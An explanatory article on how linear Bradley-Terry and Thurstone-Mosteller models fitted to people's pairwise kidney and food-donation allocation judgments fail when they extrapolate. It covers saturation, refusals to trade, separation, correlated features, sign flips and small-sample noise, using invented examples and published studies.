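# How preference models fitted to people's pairwise allocation judgments fail when they extrapolate

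## What is fitted when people choose between two possible recipients?

When there are too few kidneys or food donations for everyone who needs them, deciding who comes first depends partly on moral judgments, such as whether a long wait should count for more than a large medical benefit. Researchers can collect these judgments through pairwise comparisons, in which they describe two possible recipients and ask a person which one should get the kidney or donation. They ask a person or a group many of these questions, fit a statistical model to the answers, and use the model to rank candidates whom nobody has compared.

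*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap them. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues) used it to decide which organisation should receive a food donation. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applied it to cases where a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it will harm one group of people or another.

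In all these settings there are far more possible cases than anyone could put to a person. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that the number of scenarios is infinite if even one attribute, such as age, is continuous. Small designs also produce too many cases. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) analyses two sets of kidney judgments. In one set, patients are described by five attributes with three to five possible values each, which gives 405 distinct patients and 81,810 possible pairs. After data cleaning, the average participant had given about 330 answers. For the other pairs, the model's prediction depends on the form the researchers chose for it.

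### One comparison as a row of data

In the other set of judgments, participants saw two patients side by side and chose one. Four recorded attributes, or features, described each patient: alcoholic drinks per day, number of child dependents, decades of life gained from the transplant, and past serious violent crimes. The analysis represents each patient as a vector, which is a list of their feature values.

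In this invented example, a person has answered questions about kidney patients described by two features, years waiting and life-years gained from the transplant. The questions covered waits of 0 to 10 years and gains of 1 to 20 life-years, which are the sampled ranges of the two features. One question asked the person to choose between candidate A, who had waited 6 years and would gain 5 life-years, and candidate B, who had waited 2 years and would gain 10.

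To turn this question into data, the analyst subtracts B's vector from A's, which gives +4 years waiting and −5 life-years. The analyst then records the answer as 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. Swapping the two candidates would reverse both signs and the answer, so it does not matter which patient is labeled A. The subtraction discards the original values, so a wait of 6 years against 2 gives the same +4 as a wait of 10 years against 6. That loss is harmless if four extra years matter equally everywhere on the scale, as the usual model assumes.

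### From a score to the chance of a choice

The usual model gives each candidate a number, the score, and the candidate with the higher score has priority. (Many papers call it utility.) In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the features:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the candidate's feature values, and each weight w is how much one extra unit of its feature adds to the score. If the weights in the invented example are 0.4 per year waiting and 0.2 per life-year gained, A scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 and B scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8.

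| Invented example | Candidate A | Candidate B | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years waiting | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Life-years gained | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Score | 3.4 | 2.8 | +0.6 |

A has the higher score, but people hesitate and may answer the same question differently on another day. A choice rule therefore turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The most common rule is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

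P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

For the invented pair, the gap is 0.6, so the model predicts that the person picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or about 65 per cent. The predicted probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 88 per cent when the gap is 2, and 98 per cent when it is 4.

The Thurstone-Mosteller model uses normally distributed noise instead of the logistic function. It adds a random error to each candidate's score, and the person picks the candidate whose score is then higher. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, write the probability in both models as F(w · difference), where F is either the logistic or the normal curve. The choice of curve matters little for the invented pair. The normal curve is steeper, so fitting it to the same answers would give weights smaller by a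 factor of roughly 1.6, but the predicted chance would still be close to 65 per cent. Both models use the weighted sum, which is the subject of most of what follows.

Some papers write Bradley-Terry as a ratio, P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B), which is the same model with each p equal to e raised to the candidate's score. Freedman and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary survey of 100 people about three patients, a, b and c, in which 63 people choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. The best-fitting values of p are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which imply chances of 0.64, 0.71 and 0.59. These differ slightly from the survey shares, even though people compared all three pairs, because the model has only two free numbers to fit three shares.

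A score is also easy to misread as an amount of moral worth. If people choose a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, the ratio form gives the young patient a value nine times as high. Noothigattu and colleagues use this case to warn that society does not necessarily value the young patient nine times as much. A wide gap in scores means that the choice is predictable, which it can be even when people have only a slight reason for it.

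### Why the fit is a logistic regression

Fitting means finding the weights under which the recorded answers are most probable. With Bradley-Terry and a linear score this is a standard statistical procedure, as one line of algebra shows. Take the logarithm of the odds of choosing A:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = score(A) − score(B) = w · (x_A − x_B)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the feature differences. This is logistic regression with the feature differences as inputs, the yes-or-no answer as the outcome and no intercept. Cousins and colleagues derive the same equivalence from axioms about choice, and their baseline logistic model is a regression on feature differences. If the noise is normal, the procedure becomes the closely related probit regression.

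The intercept drops out because any constant added to every score cancels in the subtraction. In the invented example, scores of 103.4 and 102.8 would predict the same choices as 3.4 and 2.8. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine a score function only up to a constant shift. A score of 3.4 therefore has meaning only relative to another patient's score, and cannot show that a patient deserves a kidney.

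The same cancellation can leave a weight undetermined. If both candidates had the same value of some feature in every question, the difference is always zero, and every weight on that feature fits the answers equally well. Weights can also be undetermined when features always vary together. The self-driving-car data of Noothigattu and colleagues record how many people or animals of each of twenty types are at risk, and also the total. Adding 1 to the weight on the total and subtracting 1 from the weight on every type would leave all scores unchanged. This doesn't affect the ranking, because the total is always the sum of the counts for each type, but it means that nobody can read the separate weights as a record of what people care about.

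### From pairs to a ranked pool

Two groups working in parallel fitted linear scores to moral comparisons. Freedman and colleagues estimated the scores of their kidney patients in two ways, one of them as a weighted sum of attributes. Noothigattu and colleagues used a linear score in a four-step voting system. People first compare pairs of alternatives. The system then fits a linear Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers and averages everyone's weights to get a single summary model. When a real dilemma arises, it picks the available option with the highest summary score. Noothigattu and colleagues justify this choice by proving that, under the summary model, the highest-scoring option wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in somebody's ranking. Most familiar voting rules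 meet these conditions.

"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" uses 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to Moral Machine, a website that shows people crash dilemmas. That is about 14 answers per person for a model with 23 features, which the paper acknowledges may be too few for accurate individual models. In a simulation with ten features, the fitted models picked the correct winner out of five alternatives 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent after 100. But the simulated voters were built to have linear scores, so the simulation tested how quickly the procedure finds existing weights and did not test whether real people weigh features this way.

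They chose a linear score because they wanted a simple case to illustrate the framework. With a linear score, the fitting problem has a single maximum, which a computer can find quickly even for a million voters, and the weights are easy to average. They note that a richer score would need new methods for both fitting and averaging. Procaccia (2026), who co-wrote the paper, still presented the same linear Thurstone-Mosteller fit in a Harvard lecture, with food donations as the example.

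The weights are enough to rank a pool of patients. To rank 100 candidates, the computer calculates 100 weighted sums and sorts them, without comparing all 4,950 pairs. If the invented example also includes a candidate C, with 9 years waiting and 4 life-years to gain, C scores 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.4. C then ranks first, ahead of A at 3.4 and B at 2.8, even if the person never saw C. The ranking also has no cycles, even if the person's own answers did.

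### Three ways to leave the data

Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting recovers the true choice probabilities for the pairs that the comparison data cover, provided that some Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices exactly, the researcher's family of models includes it, and the data are unlimited. The theorem gives no guarantee for other pairs. A linear score extends to those pairs by assuming that people add up features at constant rates. If people really do this, and the questions varied the features enough to determine every weight, then the weights hold everywhere. If people do so only roughly, or only over the range they were shown, the fit inside that range can look good while the predictions outside it are wrong.

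Extrapolation means using a model on cases that the questions did not cover. A case can fall outside the questions in three ways.

A feature value can lie outside its sampled range. In the second dataset that Cousins and colleagues used, the patients had waited 0, 2 or 4 years, so a wait of seven years is outside the range. In the invented example, the limit is 10 years. A candidate who has waited 15 years receives 0.4 × 15 = 6.0 points for the wait. The five years past the limit add 2.0 of those points, the same as any five years within it, but no answer supports or contradicts that figure. To notice the problem, the analyst has to check the original values, because the regression inputs contain only differences, and 15 years against 14 produces the same difference as 1 year against 0.

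A candidate can also combine values that are each in range but never appeared together. Suppose none of the invented questions described anyone with both a wait above 8 years and a gain above 15 life-years. The model still gives a candidate with 9 years and 18 life-years a score of 3.6 + 3.6 = 7.2, by adding two amounts learned from other kinds of patient. This sum is right only if the value of one feature does not depend on the other. Sometimes it does depend on it. For example, the more flexible model that Cousins and colleagues fitted to one participant gave weight to life gained only when the patient had no dependents. With continuous features, nearly every new candidate is trivially a new combination, so the concern is about whole regions where no question fell.

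Finally, two patients can each fall within the sampled ranges but differ by more than any pair the person saw. Suppose the invented questions only paired patients whose waits differed by at most 4 years and whose gains differed by at most 5 life-years, as A's and B's do. The pool now contains D, who has waited 10 years and would gain 2 life-years, and E, who has not waited and would gain 20. The person may have seen patients just like D and patients just like E, but never in the same question. D scores 4.0 + 0.4 = 4.4 and E scores 0 + 4.0 = 4.0. The model therefore puts D first and predicts that the person would agree about 60 per cent of the time, although the kidney would give E ten times as many years of life.

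## How does a model that fits people's choices come to imply extreme trade-offs?

In the invented pool, the linear model ranked D above E because D's ten extra years of waiting added more points than E's eighteen extra life-years. Dividing the weight on waiting, 0.4, by the weight on life-years, 0.2, gives an exchange rate, the amount of one feature that offsets one unit of another in the model's score. Here, one year of waiting offsets two life-years.

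A linear model applies the same exchange rate to every patient, so the twenty-fifth year on the list offsets two life-years, just as the first does. A long enough wait can therefore overturn any advantage in life-years. If one patient would gain G more life-years than another, the model reverses their order once the second patient has waited more than G/2 years longer. An advantage of 19 life-years is overturned when the difference in waiting time exceeds 9.5 years. To stop waiting from ever outweighing a medical benefit, a linear model would have to give waiting no weight.

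Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012) published exchange rates of this kind in *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*. They gave pairwise comparisons to 908 British kidney patients, 113 healthcare professionals, and smaller groups of carers and donors, in questionnaires of nine questions each. The fitted model gave every year of waiting the same weight, and the researchers expressed the values of the other attributes in years of waiting. Among patients, one extra dependent was worth 1.43 years. Having a moderate rather than a severe disease affecting life expectancy was worth 15.32 years to patients and 19.42 to professionals.

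But the questions showed only three waiting times: one month, two years and ten years. Two candidates could never differ by more than ten years, so nobody weighed a disease against a fifteen-year difference. The model fitted to patients' answers favours the moderately ill candidate over the severely ill one at every difference in waiting that a question could contain, all else being equal. The figure of 15.32 years comes from extending a straight line until the two candidates tie. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, 13.45 to 17.20 years, is also entirely above the range people saw. The interval allows for error in the weights but assumes that the line stays straight.

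### A judge for whom waiting stops counting

In a new pair from the invented example, A has waited 25 years and would gain 1 life-year, while B has waited 5 years and would gain 20. The linear model gives A a score of 0.4 × 25 + 0.2 × 1 = 10.2 and B a score of 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.0. The gap of 4.2 gives a predicted probability of 98.5 per cent that the person will choose A.

Now suppose the person values waiting in exactly this way up to 10 years and gives nothing for any year after that. Ten years is then the point of saturation, past which more waiting adds nothing to a candidate's claim. The person's score for a candidate is

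0.4 × (years waiting, up to a maximum of 10) + 0.2 × (life-years gained)

A now scores 4.0 + 0.2 = 4.2 and B still scores 6.0, so this judge would choose A only 14 per cent of the time. The next table keeps B fixed and varies how long A has waited.

| Invented example: years A has waited | A's score in the linear model | Chance of choosing A, linear model | Chance of choosing A, judge with a 10-year cap |
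| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.2 | 14% | 14% |
| 14.5 | 6.0 | 50% | 14% |
| 20 | 8.2 | 90% | 14% |
| 25 | 10.2 | 98.5% | 14% |
| 30 | 12.2 | 99.8% | 14% |

For every pair in the sampled range of 0 to 10 years, the two formulas give the same scores and therefore the same probabilities, so any set of answers is equally likely under both. More questions from that range would estimate the weights of 0.4 and 0.2 more precisely, but no number of them could distinguish the two models from each other or from any other curve that follows the same line up to 10 years. An analyst who reports the linear model has chosen it for a reason other than its fit to the answers, usually simplicity.

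France uses a score with a similar cap to rank adults waiting for a kidney. According to Agence de la biomédecine's *French Adult Kidney Allocation Policy Handbook*, points for time on the waiting list rise linearly for ten years, to a maximum of 200. Points for time on dialysis also stop rising after ten years. If a patient isn't on dialysis, the waiting-list points stop rising after the first year.

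*Fixing a Mismatch*, an article on kidney allocation, argues for a limit on the waiting time that patients can build up before they start dialysis. In its example, a 68-year-old who isn't yet on dialysis outscores a 40-year-old who has spent five years on it, because the older patient has been listed for longer. Both documents concern official rules, so they're weak evidence of what the public thinks. But they show that people who have thought hard about kidney allocation sometimes want waiting time to stop counting past some point.

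### Why the predicted probability keeps rising

The 98.5 per cent for the invented pair is higher than the model's probability for any question it was fitted to. If those questions paired patients who differed by at most 4 years of waiting and 5 life-years, as before, the largest gap in score was 1.6 + 1.0 = 2.6, which gives a probability of 93 per cent. The new pair has a gap of 4.2 because A's wait is so far beyond the sampled range. Each further year of waiting adds another 0.4 to the gap and pushes the probability closer to 100 per cent, because the formula treats years outside the sampled range the same as years inside it.

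This probability is the share of occasions on which the person would choose A over B if the linear model were correct. It reflects the person's hesitation but not any doubt about whether the score is linear, so it is not the chance that the model is right about A and B.

Analysts can also allow for uncertainty about the weights by averaging the prediction over all the weights that are plausible given the data. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, shows how little this can change the prediction. Averaging roughly multiplies the score gap by a number below 1, which is smaller when the weights are more uncertain. In the textbook's example, multiplying a gap of 10 by 0.9 lowers the probability from 99.995 to 99.988 per cent. The same factor would lower the invented figure of 98.5 per cent to 97.8. Greater uncertainty would lower it more, but every set of weights in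 the average still belongs to a linear model, so the average doesn't include the possibility that the judge has a 10-year cap.

Neural networks can have the same problem. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that, under a mild condition, the confidence of a common type of network approaches 100 per cent as inputs move further from the data in almost any direction.

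### How twenty people explained their decisions

So far, the only examples of the cap have come from an invented judge and some official rules. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, looked for such patterns by asking people to explain their reasoning. They interviewed 20 members of the American public online between January and July 2024. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. They said which features should and should not count, then talked through three pairwise comparisons.

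The researchers described each patient by six features: life-years gained, number of dependents, obesity level, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and past serious crimes. For the first comparison, they set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other and kept everything else equal. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone, and the researchers chose them because many people in an earlier study had changed their answers when shown the same comparisons again. This group also split over them, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

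Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise counted units unequally. Three of them cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One explained that a child's suffering on losing a parent is enormous whether one child or two are affected. For someone who thinks this way, the first dependent can offset several years of waiting and the second none, but a linear model has to give both the same weight. The 1.43 years per dependent in Clark and colleagues is a constant rate of this kind, fitted to questions about patients with zero, one or four dependents.

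Some participants also applied thresholds to waiting time. The interviewers had told participants that people on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, and four participants counted waiting only when it fell in that range. A constant exchange rate doesn't fit their judgments of short waits, since the first four years add nothing to a patient's priority. It's less clear how these four would judge a 25-year wait. Someone who sees a long wait as a sign of danger might give it even more weight after ten years.

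Seven participants set aside small differences, even in features they cared about. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting and based the decision on a five-year difference in life expectancy. The exchange rate is zero for small gaps and jumps once the gap is large enough to notice. Ignoring small differences can produce choices that no score could reproduce. Suppose a judge picks the patient with the longer wait if the waits differ by more than two years, and otherwise picks the one who would gain more life. F has waited 0 years and would gain 12 life-years, G has waited 2 and would gain 11, and H has waited 4 and would gain 10. The judge chooses F over G and G over H, but H over F. Any score would have to put F above G, G above H, and H above F, which is impossible.

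Four participants added up points when a decision was hard. One gave the first patient three points, for dependents, life-years and a normal weight, and the second patient two, for working hours and time on the list. The participant also said that dependents and life-years counted for more. Such a tally resembles a linear model because it adds up reasons, but each point records only which patient is ahead on one feature. An advantage of one life-year earns the same point as an advantage of nineteen. In the invented pair, A would get one point for waiting and B one for life-years, so a simple tally would tie whether A had waited 6 years or 25.

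Other participants let one feature change the importance of another. Two counted child dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. Their exchange rate therefore differs between younger and older patients, though it could be constant within each group. Eight participants settled difficult comparisons on a single prominent feature, often after dismissing the others. If they would do this no matter how large the other differences were, they have no exchange rate.

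Some of the interview evidence favours the linear model. At the end of the interviews, participants rated five descriptions of how a person might decide. Most picked the one closest to a linear model, in which a person gives each feature a weight and adds or compares the weights. A set of if-then rules came second. But participants could say only which features mattered more, not their exact weights. Keswani and colleagues conclude that thresholds and interactions make linear models hard to justify, and Cousins and colleagues later built models that can represent thresholds and diminishing returns. An analyst can also add a threshold to a linear model as another feature, but only if the analyst knows where the threshold is.

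Three comparisons per person are too few to test whether the rules people described would predict their choices. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and many mixed up how they had decided with the rule they thought a policy should follow. The study had only 20 volunteers, so it can't show how common each rule is in the population. Still, it gives analysts a reason to check whether the exchange rate is constant before assuming that it is.

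Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful for making such decisions, and 17 urged caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea that a computer could do "the cold math" and spare people the guilt. Another worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might therefore set different priorities. That worry is justified for the invented judge with the 10-year cap. The linear model matches this judge on every question asked, but when one patient has waited 25 years, it picks the patient the judge would not choose.

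### People who never trade

Some people seem to refuse trade-offs altogether. Another invented judge, for example, always gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer and looks at life-years only if the waits are equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

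Suppose each question set one extra year of waiting against an advantage of up to 10 life-years, and the judge always gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longer. A linear model reproduces these answers as long as its weight on waiting is more than 10 times its weight on life-years, so ratios of 11, 12 and 1,000 all fit. With a ratio of 12, the model ranks that patient first until the other patient's advantage reaches 12 life-years, where the two tie. At 13, it gives the kidney to the patient with the shorter wait, which this judge would never do.

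With a larger ratio, it takes a larger difference in life-years to cause the reversal. If waits come in whole years and gains run from 1 to 20 life-years, any ratio above 19 gives the judge's answer for every possible pair. But if the hospital records waits by the day, one extra day of waiting must outweigh 19 life-years, so the ratio has to exceed 19 × 365 = 6,935. If two waits can be arbitrarily close together, no finite ratio is enough.

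The opposite mistake is also possible, because a person who always chose the longer wait might have switched at 11 life-years if asked. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that people who always follow one attribute give researchers no information about their exchange rates. It calls a complete refusal to trade implausible and suggests that the survey may not have offered a large enough improvement in another attribute. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* likewise allows that a traveller who always takes the fastest option may be extremely sensitive to time but still willing to switch for a big enough incentive.

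People may also follow one feature to avoid a hard decision. One participant in the kidney interviews called the third comparison really difficult and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", went by life-years. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* says it is usually impossible to tell from the choices whether such a pattern is a real preference or a shortcut. This matters for extrapolation because someone who really puts life-years first would still do so for larger differences, while someone taking a shortcut might reconsider.

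### Why consistent answers leave the weights undecided

The judge who never trades also creates a problem for the fitting procedure, because scaling up both weights always makes the judge's answers more probable. In the hardest question, the chosen patient has waited one year longer but would gain 10 fewer life-years. With weights of 12 for waiting and 1 for life-years, the gap in score is 12 − 10 = 2, so the model gives the judge's answer a probability of 88 per cent. With weights of 24 and 2, the gap is 4 and the probability rises to 98 per cent. With 60 and 5, it is 99.995 per cent. The exchange rate is 12 in all three cases, and the rankings are identical.

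Larger weights therefore always fit better. As the weights grow without limit, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, and the likelihood, which is the probability of all the answers together, approaches 1 without reaching it. Statisticians call this situation separation, because some set of weights puts the chosen candidate ahead in every question. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* gives the same argument and adds that, if infinite weights are allowed, every set of weights that separates the data is a solution. For the invented judge, that includes every ratio above 10.

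*Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) credits Albert and Anderson with proving in 1984 that at least one estimate is infinite exactly when the data are separated. Its example is a Bradley-Terry model of 262 basketball games. The model fits best when a team that has only lost is given a strength of minus infinity, so the chart of team strengths leaves out the usual estimate for the Philadelphia 76ers, who had yet to win a game that season.

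Separation can also be partial. Suppose the judge always favours the patient who has waited longer but wavers between patients who have waited equally long, sometimes choosing the one who would gain less. The answers about equal waits keep the weight on life-years finite, while the weight on waiting still grows without limit. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this quasi-complete separation, in which some fitted probabilities reach 1 and others do not. The exchange rate therefore also grows without limit. That is right for this judge, but it would be wrong for someone who would have given way at 11 life-years, and both could have given the same answers.

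Real people are less consistent than the invented judge, so separation is unlikely when one person answers hundreds of questions. But *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* notes that separation becomes more probable as the sample shrinks. When a model has more features than each person gave answers, as in the Moral Machine data, some set of weights will nearly always reproduce all of a person's answers, even if those answers were random.

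A computer still prints finite weights in these cases because it has to stop somewhere. Different programs have different stopping rules, and their estimates from separated data can vary considerably, according to the same article. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove a result about gradient descent, a standard method that improves the weights in small steps. With separated data, the ratio between the weights approaches the one that keeps the closest answers as far from a tie as possible, relative to the size of the weights.

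To work out this ratio for the invented judge who never trades, suppose the judge also answers some questions about patients with equal waits, and always chooses the one who would gain more life-years. Two kinds of answers then have the smallest gap in score. In the first, the judge chooses a patient who has waited one year longer over one who would gain 10 more life-years, so the gap is the weight on waiting minus 10 times the weight on life-years. In the second, the waits are equal and the patients differ by g life-years, the smallest difference in any such question, so the gap is g times the weight on life-years. The method makes the two gaps equal, so the ratio is 10 + g.

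The fitted ratio is 11 if the smallest difference was 1 life-year, 12 if it was 2, and 15 if it was 5. The judge's view is the same in all three cases, so the number of life-years needed to outweigh a year of waiting depends on the smallest difference the questionnaire included between patients with equal waits. These figures also assume that the analyst lets the program run for long enough, since Soudry and colleagues show that it approaches the final ratio very slowly.

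An analyst can avoid infinite weights by penalising large ones, and the basketball paper shows that one such penalty always gives finite estimates. But the penalty also affects the exchange rate between waiting time and life-years. Suppose the invented judge gave only two answers, choosing a year of waiting over 10 life-years, and choosing 2 extra life-years when the waits were equal. If the analyst subtracts 0.005 times the sum of the squared weights from the log-likelihood, the best-fitting exchange rate is about 17 life-years per year of waiting. With a penalty a tenth as large, it is about 13.4, and it approaches 12 as the penalty shrinks further. The judge's answers are consistent with all of these rates.

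### When a linear model is right about extreme cases

Some people accept unlimited trade-offs, and for them a linear model may be correct. Four participants in the interviews by Keswani and colleagues valued waiting time because they thought it fair that those who had waited longest should come first. This reason does not obviously stop applying after ten years. Others counted waiting as time spent ill or on dialysis, and someone with that view could reasonably say that a patient who has waited 25 years has a far stronger claim than one who has waited 10.

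A cap also has extreme implications. For the invented judge with saturation at 10 years, a patient who has waited 40 years has no stronger claim than one who has waited 10, and a single extra life-year would put the second patient first. Many people would find that at least as hard to accept as the linear model's choice of A over B. Since the answers within the sampled range support both models equally, A's 98.5 per cent doesn't by itself prove that the linear model has failed. To judge whether it has, the analyst needs to know what the person thinks about long waits.

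Researchers can test whether people accept these extreme trade-offs by asking about them. In the invented example, a researcher could keep B as before and describe A as having waited 10, 15, 20 and then 25 years. A person with a constant exchange rate would start to favour A at about 14.5 years, while the judge with the cap would still choose B most of the time. If the person's answers switched near 14.5 years, and switched for other pairs where the linear model predicts, that would be good evidence for the unlimited trade-off.

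Researchers can also ask people to fill in a missing value that would give two patients equal claims. Keswani and colleagues suggest this method for locating the point where a person is undecided. Suppose B has waited 5 years and would gain 20 life-years. If A would gain 10 life-years, both the linear judge and the judge with the cap would say that A must have waited 10 years. If A would gain only 1, the linear judge would say 14.5 years, and the judge with the cap would say that no wait is long enough. Earlier research on economic preferences found that people's trade-offs can differ depending on whether they fill in a value or choose between two options, so a constant exchange rate would be more convincing if it appeared in both kinds of answer.

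## Why do fitted weights take the wrong sign or attach to features people think irrelevant?

A fitted model has a sign flip when a feature lowers a candidate's score although the person counts it in the candidate's favour, or the reverse. The linear model for the invented judge with the 10-year cap doesn't have this fault. It differs from the judge on very long waits, but waiting raises a patient's priority for both. A spurious weight is a non-zero weight on a feature that the person doesn't regard as a reason. For instance, some participants in the food-donation project rejected the weight that their models put on an organisation's size. Sign flips and spurious weights can arise even when people answer sensibly and the computer fits their answers correctly.

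### Two features that move together

Suppose an analyst asks people which of two areas should receive a food donation and describes each area by its poverty rate and average income. The analyst standardises both features to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the sample, standardised income is always the exact negative of standardised poverty.

If every sampled area with poverty p has income −p, weights of 0.5 on poverty and −0.5 on income give it a score of 0.5p − 0.5(−p) = p. Weights of 2 on poverty and 1 on income also give 2p + (−p) = p. The two models score every sampled area identically, so they predict every answer equally well. But if two new areas have equal poverty and one has an income one standard deviation higher, the first model scores the richer area 0.5 lower, while the second scores it 1 higher and sends it the food.

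Any other weights fit too, as long as the poverty weight minus the income weight equals 1. If the analyst adds a small penalty on the sum of squared weights, the fitted weights will be close to 0.5 for poverty and −0.5 for income. This split comes from the penalty, not from anything the person said, even though it looks sensible. If the person cares only about poverty, the correct weights are 1 and 0, so the penalised model's weight on income is spurious.

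Strong correlations cause much the same problem as exact ones, which are rare in real data. The standard error of a weight is how far the estimate typically falls from the true value. When two features have a correlation of r, the standard errors of their weights grow by a factor of about 1/√(1 − r²), which is 2.3 for a correlation of −0.9 and 7.1 for −0.99.

Analysts who invent the candidates can avoid most correlation between features by drawing each one at random, though small sets will still contain some by accident. Keh, Wong and colleagues wrote 30 descriptions of kidney patients for *The Allocation of a Scarce Medical Resource*, a study of lifestyle and priority. Across these patients, days of smoking and days of exercise per week have a correlation of −0.43, which widens the standard errors by only about 11 per cent. Analysts who use real candidates have to accept the correlations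 they find, and poverty and income are probably more strongly correlated than smoking and exercise are here.

### A preferred size in the middle

Another invented judge of food donations thinks that an organisation serving 500 people is ideal, because smaller ones waste food and larger ones have other suppliers. The judge's score falls with the squared distance from 500:

score = −0.1 × (size − 5)², with size in hundreds of people

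For two organisations of sizes x and y, in hundreds of people, the difference in score is 0.1 × (x − y) × (10 − x − y). The judge therefore prefers the larger organisation when they have fewer than 1,000 people in total, and the smaller one when they have more.

A linear model has only one weight for all of these cases. If the sampled sizes are spread evenly, the least-squares line through the judge's scores has a slope of 0.2 × (5 − the midpoint of the sampled range). The next table uses that slope as the weight. A Bradley-Terry fit would give weights of different sizes but the same signs.

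| Invented example: sizes in the questions | Weight per 100 people | Chance of choosing 1,000 over 500 | Chance of choosing 100 over 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 400 | +0.6 | 95% | 8% |
| 0 to 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 600 to 1,000 | −0.6 | 5% | 92% |
| The judge's own choices | (no single weight) | 8% | 17% |

The same judge appears to favour large organisations, favour small ones, or be indifferent to size, depending on which sizes the analyst asked about. The zero weight is the easiest to misread, because the analyst may conclude that size is irrelevant to a judge who would choose a size of 500 over 1,000 about 92 per cent of the time.

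Many people probably think normal body weight is best and either extreme is worse. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) described kidney patients on a six-step scale from underweight through normal weight to very morbidly obese. If an analyst numbers the steps 1 to 6 and fits one weight to the answers of someone who thinks normal is best, the fitted weight will usually be negative, because four of the six steps lie above normal. A negative weight makes the model rank an underweight patient above an otherwise identical patient of normal weight.

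A more flexible model can make the same mistake if the questions cover mostly one side of the peak. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network fitted to comparisons between a simulated robot's attempts to feed a patient. The network could represent a peak at the patient's mouth. But most of the attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving further in that direction nearly always went with a better result. The fitted score kept rising past the mouth, and a robot trained to maximise it moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

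### Fifty answers and eight weights

Even with a linear judge and unrelated features, a weight can take the wrong sign because there are too few answers. Suppose a person answers 50 questions about candidates with eight standardised features, and in each question picks the higher-scoring candidate with a probability of about 80 per cent. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the standard error of each weight is then roughly

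1 / √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 2) = 0.25

The term 0.8 × 0.2 reflects how much information each answer gives about the weights, and 2 is the variance of the difference between two standardised values. The true figure is perhaps a tenth higher, because some of the features will correlate by chance in only 50 questions. The figure would be almost the same with seven features.

A 95 per cent interval extends about 0.5 on either side of the estimate, so a fitted weight of 0.5 is compatible with a true weight anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1. A feature with a true weight of 0.2 gets a negative estimate about 21 per cent of the time. A feature the person ignores still gets a fitted weight of at least 0.2 in one direction or the other about 42 per cent of the time. If the person ignores three of the eight features, at least one of them gets a spurious weight that large about 81 per cent of the time. Halving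 the standard error takes four times as many answers, or 200.

Wrong signs are more likely when features are correlated. If income has a true weight of −0.5, its estimate is positive about 2 per cent of the time when income is unrelated to the other features, and about 19 per cent of the time when its correlation with poverty is −0.9.

The kidney study by Keh and colleagues shows how little one person's answers can establish. Its 99 British and Singaporean participants each answered 60 questions about patients described by alcohol intake, smoking, weight, exercise, diet and gender. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers and divided each weight by its standard error to get a z-value. By convention, a weight counts as distinguishable from zero if its z-value is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

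| Feature | Average z-value | Standard deviation across participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alcohol intake | −1.66 | 2.00 |
| Smoking | −1.59 | 1.50 |
| Obesity | −0.98 | 1.84 |
| Exercise | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Gender | −0.07 | 0.98 |
| Vegetarian or vegan diet | −0.04 | 0.98 |

For the group as a whole, the evidence that drinking, smoking, obesity and lack of exercise lowered a patient's priority is very strong. For a typical participant, even the weight on alcohol falls short of the convention. (Separation could also push some z-values towards zero, because it inflates a weight's standard error even more than the weight itself.)

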